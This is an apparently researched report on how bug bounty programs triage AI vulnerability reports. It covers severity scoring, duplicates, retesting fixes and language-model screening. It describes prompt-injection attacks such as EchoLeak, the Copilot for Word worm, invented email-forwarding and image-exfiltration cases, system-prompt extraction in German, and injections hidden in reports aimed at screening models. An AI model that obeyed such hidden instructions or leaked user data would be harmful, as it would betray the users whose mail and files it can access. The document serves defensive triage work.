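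User interaction has three values in version 4.0: none, passive and active. Debricked describes passive interaction as something the user couldn't reasonably recognise as part of an attack, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* calls it typically involuntary. Accepting an invitation to an unknown site, as in the second version of EchoLeak, looks active. The final version is harder to classify because the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question, which could be passive interaction or none. Careful triagers could disagree, so a program that gets many such reports should pick one answer and publish it.

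Version 4.0 also has separate metrics for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems, in place of the single scope metric. Under it, Microsoft and NVD would each have had to say which system they thought the EchoLeak attack had damaged, though they could still have disagreed.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI-specific alternative called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. According to Spektion's *AI Security*, it was still the current version in mid-2026.

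AIVSS takes the flaw's CVSS v4.0 score as a minimum and adds to it according to what the agent can do, on the reasoning that the same flaw can do more harm in an agent with tools and memory than in a passive program. Spektion says the calculation also includes a multiplier for current threats and a factor for existing defences. The assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, and four of these relate directly to the preconditions above.

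| Feature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone only where little is at stake | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules or a fixed seed | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
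| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Memory across sessions |

The email assistant scores 0 for autonomy if it asks for confirmation before every message, and 1 if it sends messages unaided. The scheme therefore captures a difference that CVSS only partly records, and it gives triagers a sensible list of things to check.

OWASP's scoring system gives a more variable agent a higher score, whereas a more variable attack is less likely to qualify under OpenAI's 50% rule. Both can make sense, because OWASP is rating how hard the agent is to predict and OpenAI is deciding which proofs to accept. But OWASP's non-determinism value describes the agent, so two attacks on the same assistant get the same value even if one works 5% of the time and the other works 95% of the time. OWASP argues that assessors of agents must think in terms of probability, yet none of the ten features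 it scores measures how often the attack works.

A missing confirmation prompt can count twice, first as "no user interaction" in the CVSS score and again as autonomy. The features are also ranks rather than true measurements, so the step from 0 to 0.5 may not add as much danger as the step from 0.5 to 1. OWASP itself lists this as a statistical caveat. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may have no meaningful CVSS score to start from. For now, a bounty program would probably find the list of features more useful than the final number.

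### Disagreements over severity

Microsoft and NVD accepted the same facts about EchoLeak but scored it differently. The CVE record doesn't give their reasons. Microsoft's choice of changed scope could be justified because the attack began in Copilot and took data from mailboxes, files and chats that have their own access controls. NVD may have chosen unchanged scope because Copilot was already allowed to read all of that data on the user's behalf, so the attack crossed no boundary that Copilot didn't cross in normal use.

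The finders claimed a greater loss of integrity than Microsoft or NVD did. Ravia wrote that the attack caused "the complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity", while Microsoft rated the loss of integrity as low and NVD rated it as none. Aim Labs could point out that an outsider's email controlled part of what Copilot told its user and hid where it came from. NVD could reply that no stored file or message changed. Microsoft's rating fits the evidence best, since the attacker altered only Copilot's answers, as far as either account shows. "Complete compromise" would fairly describe the risk to confidentiality.

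The published assessments differed, but there is no sign that Aim Labs contested the rating. Rehberger's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, was over whether his report qualified at all. Researchers have more reason to argue when a rating sets their reward, and HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* advises programs to explain every severity decision, even when they agree with the researcher. In one of its sample replies, a program gives a calculated CVSS score of 5.3, which is Medium, and explains that it rated the flaw High because the attacker gets direct access to a database.

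For a more contested case, the framework suggests that the program explain its reasoning and ask the researcher to describe the path to greater harm. In an AI program, that discussion will often be about one precondition, such as whether the victim has to click. The researcher can then respond with new runs in which nobody clicks.

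## Recording the finding, grouping duplicates and retesting the fix

By this stage the triager knows how often the attack works, what it needs and how much harm it can do. The engineer who has to fix the vulnerability probably saw none of the tests, so the triager's record should let that engineer repeat the attack, see where it stops working and tell whether a fix has worked.

### An invented triage record

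The record below describes an invented flaw in an invented email assistant. A hidden instruction in an incoming email makes the assistant forward one of the user's other messages to the attacker.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An email from a stranger makes the assistant forward a private message to that stranger |
| Versions tested | Web app 4.2 with model version 7b, on 3 and 4 March |
| Starting state | New test account with default settings, empty memory and 20 invented messages, one containing a random code that changes for each run; new conversation for each run |
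| Minimal steps | Send the saved email from an outside test account; ask the assistant to summarise today's mail; look for the code in the outside account |
| Result | 6 successes in 10 runs, with the number of runs fixed in advance; 95% interval 31% to 83%. In three failures the assistant ignored the instruction, and in one it warned the user |
| Preconditions | The user asks about new mail, and the assistant has permission to send (the default). No click needed. With "ask before sending" switched on, no message left in 10 runs when the tester declined |
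| Evidence | Ten conversation IDs, the original email file, the tool logs and the six forwarded messages |
| Severity | High (7.5 in CVSS 3.1), because private mail leaves without a click |
| Open doubts | Nobody has tested the phone app, attachments or an account with years of mail. All runs used one account |
| Publication | The researcher will wait for the fix |
| Fixed when | The assistant can't send mail to an address the user hasn't approved, whatever the incoming email contains |

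The "open doubts" entry stops an engineer from assuming that the phone app is safe because the record mentions only the web app. The record doesn't explain why the model obeyed, because the triager doesn't know and a confident guess could send the engineer to the wrong part of the product.

The last entry describes what the product must prevent. Checking only that the proof of concept no longer works would be simpler, but an engineer could pass that test by blocking one sentence.

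The publication entry, which records whether a flaw is already public or about to be, affects how urgent the work is. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information, but among the forms in that survey, only Google's and the one from CERT, a US coordination centre, collected it. FLARE-AI also produces reports in a machine-readable format, so a tag for the affected model can determine which developers and databases receive them.

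### Shortening a proof of concept

Researchers often send a longer attack than the engineer needs. The engineer can shorten it by deleting a sentence, running the attack many times and keeping the deletion if the success rate doesn't fall. In most software, one run would be enough. With a language model, a deletion might cut the success rate from 60% to 30%, and the attack could still work on the next run.

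Ten runs of each version may also be too few to show whether the deleted sentence matters. Suppose the full email works in six of ten runs and the shortened one in three of ten. Fisher's exact test gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this wide even if the sentence made no difference.

Small losses also add up. If each of a triager's ten deletions cuts the success rate by a tenth of its current value, the rate falls from 60% to 54% after the first deletion and to about 21% after the last. Detecting the first drop reliably would take roughly a thousand runs of each version. The triager should compare every new version with the original email, because comparing it only with the previous version would hide the accumulated loss.

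A practical method is to start with large cuts. The triager could delete half of the email, run the rest 20 times and restore the deleted half if fewer than eight runs succeed. A version that still works 60% of the time would fail this test only about 2% of the time, while one that had dropped to 30% would fail it about 77% of the time. The triager can then test smaller cuts in the same way. The shortest version that passes needs a new set of runs to measure its success rate, because it may have passed partly by luck.

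Some text that looks useless in an attack affects steps outside the model, such as search. The EchoLeak email was long so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions. If a triager shortened it and tested it by telling Copilot to read that particular email, the attack might seem to work just as well, even though a search would now rarely find the email. Test runs therefore have to include every stage of the attack.

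The triager should keep the original email and its counts alongside the shortened version, because a filter that missed the original may catch the shortened version, which may also work for a different reason. If the attack steals private data, engineers can start on the fix before anyone has finished shortening the email.

### Which reports are duplicates

Two researchers who find the same weakness will rarely send the same prompt. The decision to merge their reports determines who gets paid and how many separate problems the engineers think they have. Consider four invented reports about the email assistant:

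- **White text:** hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward a message.
- **French:** the same attack, with the hidden text in French.
- **Calendar:** hidden text in a calendar invitation makes the assistant forward a message.
- **Image:** hidden text in an email makes the assistant display an image whose web address contains the user's subject lines.

| Group reports by | Result | Main problem |
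|---|---|---|
| Wording | Four separate flaws | The program pays again for every paraphrase |
| Effect | One flaw, theft of email data | The image route stays open after engineers secure forwarding |
| Missing control | White text, French and Calendar together; Image separate | The triager has to know how the product works |
| Fix | Depends on which fix the engineers choose | The triager may not know the answer for weeks |

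The engineers can stop the first three attacks by requiring approval before the assistant sends mail. Removing hidden text from emails would stop White text, French and Image, but not Calendar.

Microsoft and HackerOne both identify duplicates by the fix they need. Microsoft marks a case as a duplicate when it "requires the same fix" as another. In HackerOne's example, different attack texts entered in the same website input field are duplicates, but the same kind of flaw in another field is a separate issue.

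This definition is harder to apply to language models, because emails, invitations and web pages all reach the model as one stream of text. Nobody yet has a model that never obeys untrusted text. If engineers treated such a model as the shared fix for all four reports, every future injection would also count as a duplicate of the first. Rehberger argues in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that prompt injection has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time, and that vendors should limit what an agent can do. If he is right, reports are best grouped by the missing control, at least until the engineers choose a fix. They can then test the grouping by running every merged report's proof of concept against the new version, and any attack that still works needs its own case.

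A single attack can also exploit several weaknesses. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, the security firm Varonis built an attack called SearchLeak from three weaknesses, each of which got past a different Copilot safeguard. Fixing one might break the chain but leave the other two available for a new attack. A triager should keep one record for the whole chain, so that its severity stays visible, and link it to a separate task for each weakness.

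If a duplicate report contains extra information that leads to a new mitigation or a faster fix, HackerOne suggests keeping the duplicate label but paying a bonus. It also advises programs to explain what two reports have in common. When a program says it had already found the flaw itself, HackerOne's basic standard calls for evidence such as the internal reference and its date.

### Microsoft's exclusion for broad mitigations

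Microsoft's exclusion for attack patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations goes further than an ordinary duplicate rule, because the exclusion can apply even if nobody has reported that particular attack. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty had the same rule.

This is reasonable when engineers are already redesigning how an assistant sends mail, since they learn little from one more paraphrase of the forwarding attack. But neither program's exclusion names the patterns it covers or sets a time limit, so a researcher can't know before submitting whether it applies, and reports in a category can go unpaid for as long as the investigation lasts.

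In its advice on ordinary duplicates, HackerOne proposes that a program stop treating new reports as duplicates once a critical flaw has gone unfixed for 90 days, a high-severity flaw for 180 days, or any flaw for a year. The program would then pay the full bounty, or perhaps half if the impact is less certain. It could also publish long-standing problems as known issues. Microsoft could make its arrangement fairer by applying similar limits to a category, though a redesign may well take longer than 90 days.

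Among researchers' published objections, the closest to this exclusion is the complaint that vendors fix one prompt and leave the category open. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, made that complaint about Copilot for Word. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes him as saying that his original report described the whole class of attack, and that changing the wording doesn't change "the underlying vulnerability or propagation mechanism". The blog itself describes Microsoft as "painfully failing" to address the flaw usefully.

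Måløy complained about the fixes, not the bounty rules, and Microsoft opened a second case for his reworded attack. Still, his case shows a risk in the exclusion. If a vendor groups differently worded attacks together when deciding payment but blocks only one wording at a time, researchers have little reason to report the next wording.

### What ten failures after a fix prove

Suppose the invented forwarding attack worked in six of ten runs before a fix and in none of ten afterwards. If the fix had no effect, all six successes would have to fall among the first ten runs by chance. The probability is

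$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{6}} = \frac{210}{38{,}760} \approx 0.0054$$

The opposite result, with all six successes after the fix, is equally unlikely. Adding the two probabilities gives Fisher's two-sided p-value of about 0.011, which is good evidence that something changed.

Ten failed runs in a row after a fix are weak evidence that the attack has stopped working. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the remaining success rate is still about 26%. A fix that only cut the rate from 60% to 20% would produce ten failures in a row about 11% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

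The change may also have nothing to do with the fix. If the test mailbox was empty or the sending tool was down, the attack would fail in all ten runs on any version. Where the old version is still available, the engineer should test it alongside the new one on the same day. The old version should still leak, and the new one should still forward a message when the request really comes from the user.

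Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against indirect injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A filter meant to recognise hostile text is probabilistic, so testing it takes many runs. Blocking a known route for stolen data is deterministic, and an engineer can test the block without the model, for instance by sending the email tool a request with an unapproved address. Ordinary software should reject that request every time, so a few well-chosen requests may be more informative than a hundred conversations with the model.

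### A fix for Copilot that a reworded prompt defeated

Måløy's attack used a Word document with hidden instructions. When Copilot drafted a new document from it, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the instructions into the new draft, which could then infect the next document. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* notes that the attack didn't spread on its own, because someone had to use Copilot with an infected file at each step.

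He reported it on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature that stopped his original wording from working, but he got a different wording to work the same week. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft opened a second case a day after he told the company.

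On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had the attack working on the even newer GPT-5.6. He gave Microsoft two more weeks before publishing on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. The attack still worked at that point, and he did not release the exact prompt.

A retest with only the original document would have passed in April. The fixes did have some value. Måløy acknowledged that each one blocked the specific prompts he had reported and forced him to write new ones. But an attacker can also write new prompts, which in this case took days at most. According to The Next Web, Microsoft says it has layered defences that block malicious instructions "at multiple points", and tells customers to review what Copilot produces.

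Fixes that don't depend on wording can also be incomplete. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses because attackers had used altered addresses to carry stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a researcher then got data out through addresses prepared in advance, which ChatGPT could use without breaking the new rule. A retest therefore has to check whether the original harm is still possible, as well as whether the new rule works.

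### Variants and regression tests

A retest of the invented email assistant might compare two possible fixes. The counts in this table are invented too.

| Test | Before any fix | After blocking the reported text | After requiring approval for new recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reworded email | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Calendar invitation | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
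| Image that carries subject lines | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| User asks to forward a message | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10, after approval |

Both fixes give the same result on the original email, so only testing the variants shows that the first fix is nearly useless. The image attack still works after either fix because it never sends an email, which confirms that it needs a separate case.

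Useful variants change the wording, the language, where the instruction is hidden and the question the user asks. Rehberger used to get Copilot's system prompt by asking for it in German instead of English. When he tried this again before a conference talk, Microsoft had blocked it. Someone other than the engineer building the fix should write some of the variants and keep them private until the retest, since an engineer who has seen them all may tune the filter to those examples.

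For a fixed number of runs, the tester has to choose between testing more variants and running each one more times. With 100 runs, the tester can try 20 variants five times each. That gives a 97% chance of catching a particular variant that works half the time, but only a 67% chance of catching one that works 20% of the time. Trying five variants 20 times each would be much more likely to catch the weaker variant, provided it was one of the five.

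Retests should also cover the settings a fix depends on. Måløy found another set of flaws in Outlook's Copilot, and iTnews reports that the fix requires an administrator to enable a feature that marks email from outside senders. A retest with the feature on does not show whether customers who have it off are protected. The record should therefore list the settings the fix depends on.

The successful attacks and their variants should then become regression tests, which engineers rerun whenever the model, system prompt, filters or tools change. A model update can bring a flaw back even if nobody has changed the fix. One failure in 30 runs may be a real leak that happens about 3% of the time. Engineers often rerun ordinary "flaky" tests, which fail occasionally, until they pass, but doing that here would hide the leak.

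Microsoft has said that its defences against prompt injection in Copilot stopped several previously reported behaviours from recurring. Researchers could better judge how much the company had ruled out if it also gave the number of runs and the variants tested.

### What the researcher hears

If Microsoft decides not to fix a flaw, its case manager tells the researcher. Otherwise, the case manager writes when a fix is ready and again when customers have it. Updates become less frequent while engineers work on the fix. A researcher who submits a duplicate report still gets these updates, as well as public credit once the flaw is fixed.

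HackerOne advises programs to finish retests in time for the researcher to publish after 90 days. It also recommends telling researchers what the fix changed, so that they can look for ways around it. If they find one, the program should treat it as a new report and pay at the same severity level as the original. Having the original researcher test the fix is especially useful for language models because someone who already knows the weakness can write good variants quickly. A vendor worried that the details will help attackers could share them privately with that researcher.

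The closing message for the invented case should describe the fix, the retest results and what remains open. It could read: "The assistant now needs approval before it sends mail to a new address. Your email failed in all 30 runs on version 4.3, as did nine variants. The image attack remains open under a separate case." The researcher then knows what to try next and what not to publish yet.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE ID

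CVE Numbering Authorities are organisations that assign CVE IDs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Many are vendors that assign IDs for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, an authority first decides whether a vulnerability exists and then whether it should get an ID. It cannot refuse an ID solely because the product uses AI. If a vendor declines to assign one, another authority with a suitable remit can do so.

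The first decision is the harder one for AI. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, notes that CVE policy reserves IDs for product weaknesses that violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. It argues that an individual model usually shouldn't get an ID, because the real vulnerabilities are in the applications and frameworks around it. Minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view from the program's AI working group, which has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injections should get IDs. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, adds that the cause may lie in the model's weights, the retrieval system, the tools or the hosting settings, so it can be hard to say what a single ID would cover.

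The clearest candidates are injections that let an attacker take or change data through a particular product. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by a Luxembourg security centre, includes an example in which an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list) in GitLab's software. The record credits a researcher who reported it through GitLab's HackerOne bounty and gives a CVSS score of 6.4. It also lists three ranges of affected versions, so customers who run GitLab on their own servers can check whether they need to update.

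Customers can't do this with a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, but an ID still lets researchers and customers refer to the same event. One ID can cover more than one attack, as with Måløy's Outlook findings, where CVE-2026-55145 covers three ways to manipulate Copilot through outside emails.

Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text are much weaker candidates for a public ID, and OpenAI's policy excludes them. System prompt extraction is less settled. CIRCL lists 29 vulnerabilities under the category for flaws in how software builds a language model's prompt. The newest, published on 11 November 2026, lets logged-in users of the product OpsTree REMS extract its hidden system prompt. Microsoft doesn't count that behaviour as a vulnerability, so the same finding can get a public ID in one product and be rejected in another.

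The CVE Program has also designed a pilot for frontier AI labs that do AI-assisted vulnerability research. It will run for six months before a formal review, and the labs must still follow the ordinary rules for assigning IDs.

HackerOne recommends having the CVE ID ready before the researcher is free to publish, so that the public write-up and the CVE record can refer to each other. For a language model flaw, the record should also state the product version and the settings under which the attack worked, because a later model with the same product name may behave differently.

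## Using language models to screen and reproduce reports

Repeating an attack, testing its preconditions and checking a fix can take a triager hours, and triagers have far more reports to check than a year ago. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 130% more than a year earlier, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Lee, who leads the company's triage teams, dates the surge to February 2026, when more advanced AI models and tools came out. Programs have responded by limiting who can report and using language models for part of the checking.

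### More reports, most of them written with AI

The search software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a typical full year, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, and blamed reports that researchers had sent with thin evidence and little or no checking.

The fullest public record comes from curl, a file-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Stenberg, describes the project's experience in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts. For years, more than 15% of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5% as "AI slop" (careless machine-written reports of imaginary flaws) increased. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

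Curl then returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The share of reports that were confirmed recovered to about 15–16%, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), even though almost every report now showed signs of AI. This suggests that AI authorship is a poor reason to reject a report. Removing the rewards may have helped, but AI tools were also improving at the time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

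AI tools still overstate their findings. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Curl may be an extreme case. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, a HackerOne co-founder said curl's experience looked "meaningfully different" from that of many other programs. Open-source projects often have few people and no platform staff to check reports first.

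### Limits on submissions

Google's bounty for open-source software changed its rules in March 2026. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes Google asking for higher-quality proof, though the article describes the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions. A proof requirement is easier to enforce than a ban because a triager can run a proof of concept but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a report.

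Other programs check the researcher's record. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on the outcomes of a researcher's past reports. Since 19 February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the project's security team through a chat channel instead. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty program.

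GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public bug bounty payouts by at least half from 27 July 2026 and fixed the reward for a critical flaw at $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Its permanent invitation-only program pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw and promises faster responses (GitHub, 2026). Researchers can qualify by doing consistently good work.

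Apple limits how many reports a researcher can submit and imposes a 30-day wait, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which relays a Financial Times story, describes how these limits kept a flaw from being reported. Bynario, an Italian startup, used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Bynario's chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at up to $200,000, though he has an interest in a high figure. Apple later contacted the company.

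Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and an earlier post on the break, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers recovered and no emergency arose, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A company that runs an AI assistant with access to private email would find such a break much harder to justify.

### How Elastic's system works

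Elastic still takes reports from the public, and has built a system that uses Claude to analyse them. HackerOne's AI screens each report first, and only those it marks for validation reach Elastic's system. The system then starts a temporary virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, where Claude works through eight stages:

1. Summarise the claim, including the product, version and supposed harm.
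2. Decide whether it describes a security flaw or intended behaviour.
3. Identify a realistic attacker and what the flaw adds to the access that person already has.
4. Check that Elastic maintains the product and still supports the version.
5. Calculate a CVSS score.
6. Work out whether software can reproduce the flaw, and in what environment.
7. Recommend reproduction, acceptance as a theoretical flaw, rejection or a request for more information.
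8. Look for signs that the researcher's wording influenced the analysis.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. For example, an attack adds little danger if it needs administrator rights that already allow the same action. Claude also receives rules specific to Elastic, such as which features are meant to fetch outside web addresses. In addition, it receives the acceptance rate for past reports in each category. Elastic found that adding these rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

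A second Claude process then reviews the report. It assesses the report and assigns its own CVSS score before it sees the first analysis, then agrees with that analysis, corrects details or disagrees. If it disagrees, the automated process stops and the report goes to an engineer. In testing, this review caught problems such as inflated scores in about 15% of cases.

If the analysis recommends reproduction, the system starts a separate, larger virtual machine with a fresh copy of the relevant Elastic products. It runs the researcher's steps there, and Claude interprets the results. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. Many of the others fail because the researcher tested an old version.

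The system posts its findings as an internal comment on the HackerOne report. An engineer reads the comment, decides what to do and handles any reply to the researcher.

Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and a reproduction attempt costs another $0.80 to $4.90. Elastic puts the total at about $2 for a typical report. It gives inconsistent figures for how many reports the system reproduces. In one passage, Elastic says the system reproduces about 30% of all reports. In another, it says the system rejects about 70% during analysis and reproduces about 40% of the rest, which would be about 12% of the total.

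### What 85% agreement leaves out

Elastic ran the system on 764 past reports with known outcomes, and its recommendation matched the engineers' decision 85% of the time. Elastic doesn't say how many of the roughly 115 disagreements were real flaws that the system would have rejected and how many were worthless reports that it would have passed on. The first kind of error could leave customers exposed, while the second would only waste time.

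It does give a second figure for a sample of 300 reports. Over five rounds of changes, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision here presumably means the share of reports the system marked for acceptance that engineers had also accepted. Readers still can't tell from these two figures how many real flaws the system missed. Both of the invented results below have an accuracy of 84% and a precision of 68%.

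| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports accepted | 23 | 79 |
| Valid reports rejected | 37 | 11 |
| Invalid reports accepted | 11 | 37 |
| Invalid reports rejected | 229 | 173 |
| Share of valid reports missed | 62% | 12% |

Elastic also adjusted its rules using its full history of more than 3,300 reports, and doesn't say whether it excluded the 764 test reports. If it included them, the 85% figure probably overstates how well the system would do on new reports. In the full history, Elastic found mistakes that it had missed in the sample, such as the system being too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Elastic has promised figures from live use once it has enough data.

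In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a similar system at the software company Splunk but refuses to give a single accuracy figure. He argues that "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of reports, known answers and a count of errors. He claims, based on his own testing, that the system works up to 20 times faster than manual triage, but he doesn't give a similar breakdown for that figure.

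Measuring agreement with the engineers also assumes their decisions were correct. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. Experienced researchers may have supplied better evidence that a text comparison misses, and some pairs came from programs with different rules. But if reputation did influence the reviewers, a system built to match their decisions could learn the same bias.

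### How well models recognise invalid reports

The same team tested whether models could tell valid reports from invalid ones. They split their collection of public HackerOne reports into a training set and a test set of 1,989 reports. GPT-5 and DeepSeek labeled each test report "valid" or "invalid". The third model, RoBERTa, is older and much smaller, but the team trained it on the training set. The last row of the table shows what a program would score by accepting every report.

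| Method | Overall accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on reports | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% |
| Accept every report | About 86% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 judged 82% of the reports correctly, but accepting every report would have scored higher because about 86% of them were valid. GPT-5 also missed nearly three-quarters of the invalid reports, which are the ones a team would want help removing.

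For reports of information disclosure, the largest category, Zheng and colleagues then sorted past rejections by reason and showed GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it still accepted 89% of valid ones. Adding only the program's list of covered products lowered its accuracy.

This is a large improvement, but 41% of the reports that GPT-5 now called invalid were valid. The method also depends on similar past cases. In one example, the system retrieved the same report that the new one cited. A program that receives a report of a new kind of attack on an AI agent may have no similar case to show the model.

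### How models overrate severity

Programs must decide how severe a reported vulnerability is, as well as whether to accept the report. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well models judge severity, using 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. The vendor and researcher had agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. Eight models scored the reports, with up to four styles of prompt.

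The best combination of model and prompt rated the severity of 49.6% of reports correctly, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Every combination rated at least 45% of reports too high, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Further training raised the best accuracy to 56.3%, but the team chose that version using the same 240 reports, so it would probably be less accurate on others.

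By examining four reports closely, Feng and colleagues identified three mistakes behind the high scores:

- **Possible harm counted as actual harm.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the researcher added that this could lead to further access. Every model that gave a usable rating recorded a high loss of confidentiality, though the flaw itself disclosed no data.
- **Serious damage mistaken for damage to another system.** This wrongly changes the CVSS "scope" value and raises the score.
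- **Missing information filled in with the worst case.** A model noted that a report was incomplete and then rated it higher.

Most of the eight models are old by the standards of late 2026. The team also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, including one about a site that let users change their email address without a password. Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the researcher hadn't claimed, and gave the flaw a score of 6.1. When the team separated the observed effect from the claimed consequences, the model's score fell to 4.2. The two published human ratings for that flaw were 8.1 and 3.5, so it is hard to say which of the model's scores was right.

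Programs could apply this separation with little effort, for example by putting one box on the form for what the researcher saw and another for what might happen as a result. Feng and colleagues also suggest that models should choose only the CVSS values and that ordinary software should calculate the score, because some models chose the right values but got the score wrong.

Models given only the text of a report tend to accept it and overrate it. Elastic's rules and historical acceptance rates make rejection more likely, so a program that adds such rules needs to check for valid reports that the system rejects, especially in categories where few reports have been accepted before.

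### When the flaw is in a language model

Most of this evidence comes from conventional software. Elastic's rules concern its own search products, and the most common reports in the HackerOne collection are about websites and leaked information. None of these teams gives separate results for prompt injections or jailbreaks, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reports of those attacks.

The most obvious difference is in reproduction. Elastic says reproducing a report turns an uncertain judgement into "a concrete yes-or-no answer", but an attack that works only in some runs needs a count of successes. Software is well suited to repeating an attack, but Elastic's virtual machines shut down after 30 minutes, which would allow at most ten three-minute runs.

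Elastic spends most of its budget for reproducing reports on having Claude interpret the results. Having Claude interpret 50 attempts separately, at $0.80 to $4.90 each, would cost $40 to $245. A vendor could avoid much of this cost by using ordinary software to check whether a planted code has reached the attacker's account.

The test environment also needs to change. Elastic can install a private copy of its products with no internet connection, but a hosted assistant usually depends on a large model running elsewhere. A vendor would need to connect the test environment to that model without letting the attack reach real accounts or outside servers.

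The screening model can also give different answers for the same report, such as "reject" on one reading and "reproduce" on the next. Elastic doesn't publish how often this happens. A program can measure it by screening a set of old reports several times, and can send any new report that gets mixed answers to a person.

Checking jailbreak reports is harder to automate because it requires judging the output, and language models used as judges accept many wrong answers. The screening model may also refuse to read a dangerous answer. The software should treat a refusal as an unfinished check and pass the report to a specialist.

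### Attack text inside the report

A report of a prompt injection normally contains the injection, so the attack may work on a language model that screens the report. For example, if the report contains the recipe page that makes assistants end every summary with "marmalade", the screening model's summary may also end with "marmalade". That would show that the attack works on the screening model, but not whether it works on the assistant named in the report.

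A researcher could cause this by accident, or could deliberately hide instructions to raise the severity, recommend a payment or reveal internal notes. Elastic considers injection through report text the most likely attack on its system, because anyone who can file a report can try it. A conventional program could filter out reports that contain instructions to an AI model, but an AI bounty program that did this would reject the proofs of concept it asked for.

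Elastic's main protection is to limit what the model can do. Claude can't message a researcher, open an engineering case or approve a bounty. It writes its findings to storage, separate software posts them as an internal comment, and a person decides on any outside action. Elastic says the access key to its HackerOne account stays in that separate software, but another passage in the same post puts the key within reach of the analysis machine. Keeping the key away from that machine would be safer for anyone copying the design.

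Other protections limit the damage if reproduction goes wrong:

- The machine that analyses reports never runs the researcher's code.
- The researcher's steps run with no internet access by default, limited memory and a five-minute limit.
- Any permitted outside connection passes through a single monitored server.
- Each machine deletes itself after 30 minutes, so a successful attack can't persist there.
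- The system doesn't learn from new reports, which stops an attacker from gradually teaching it bad habits. Elastic plans to add such learning, and would then need another protection.

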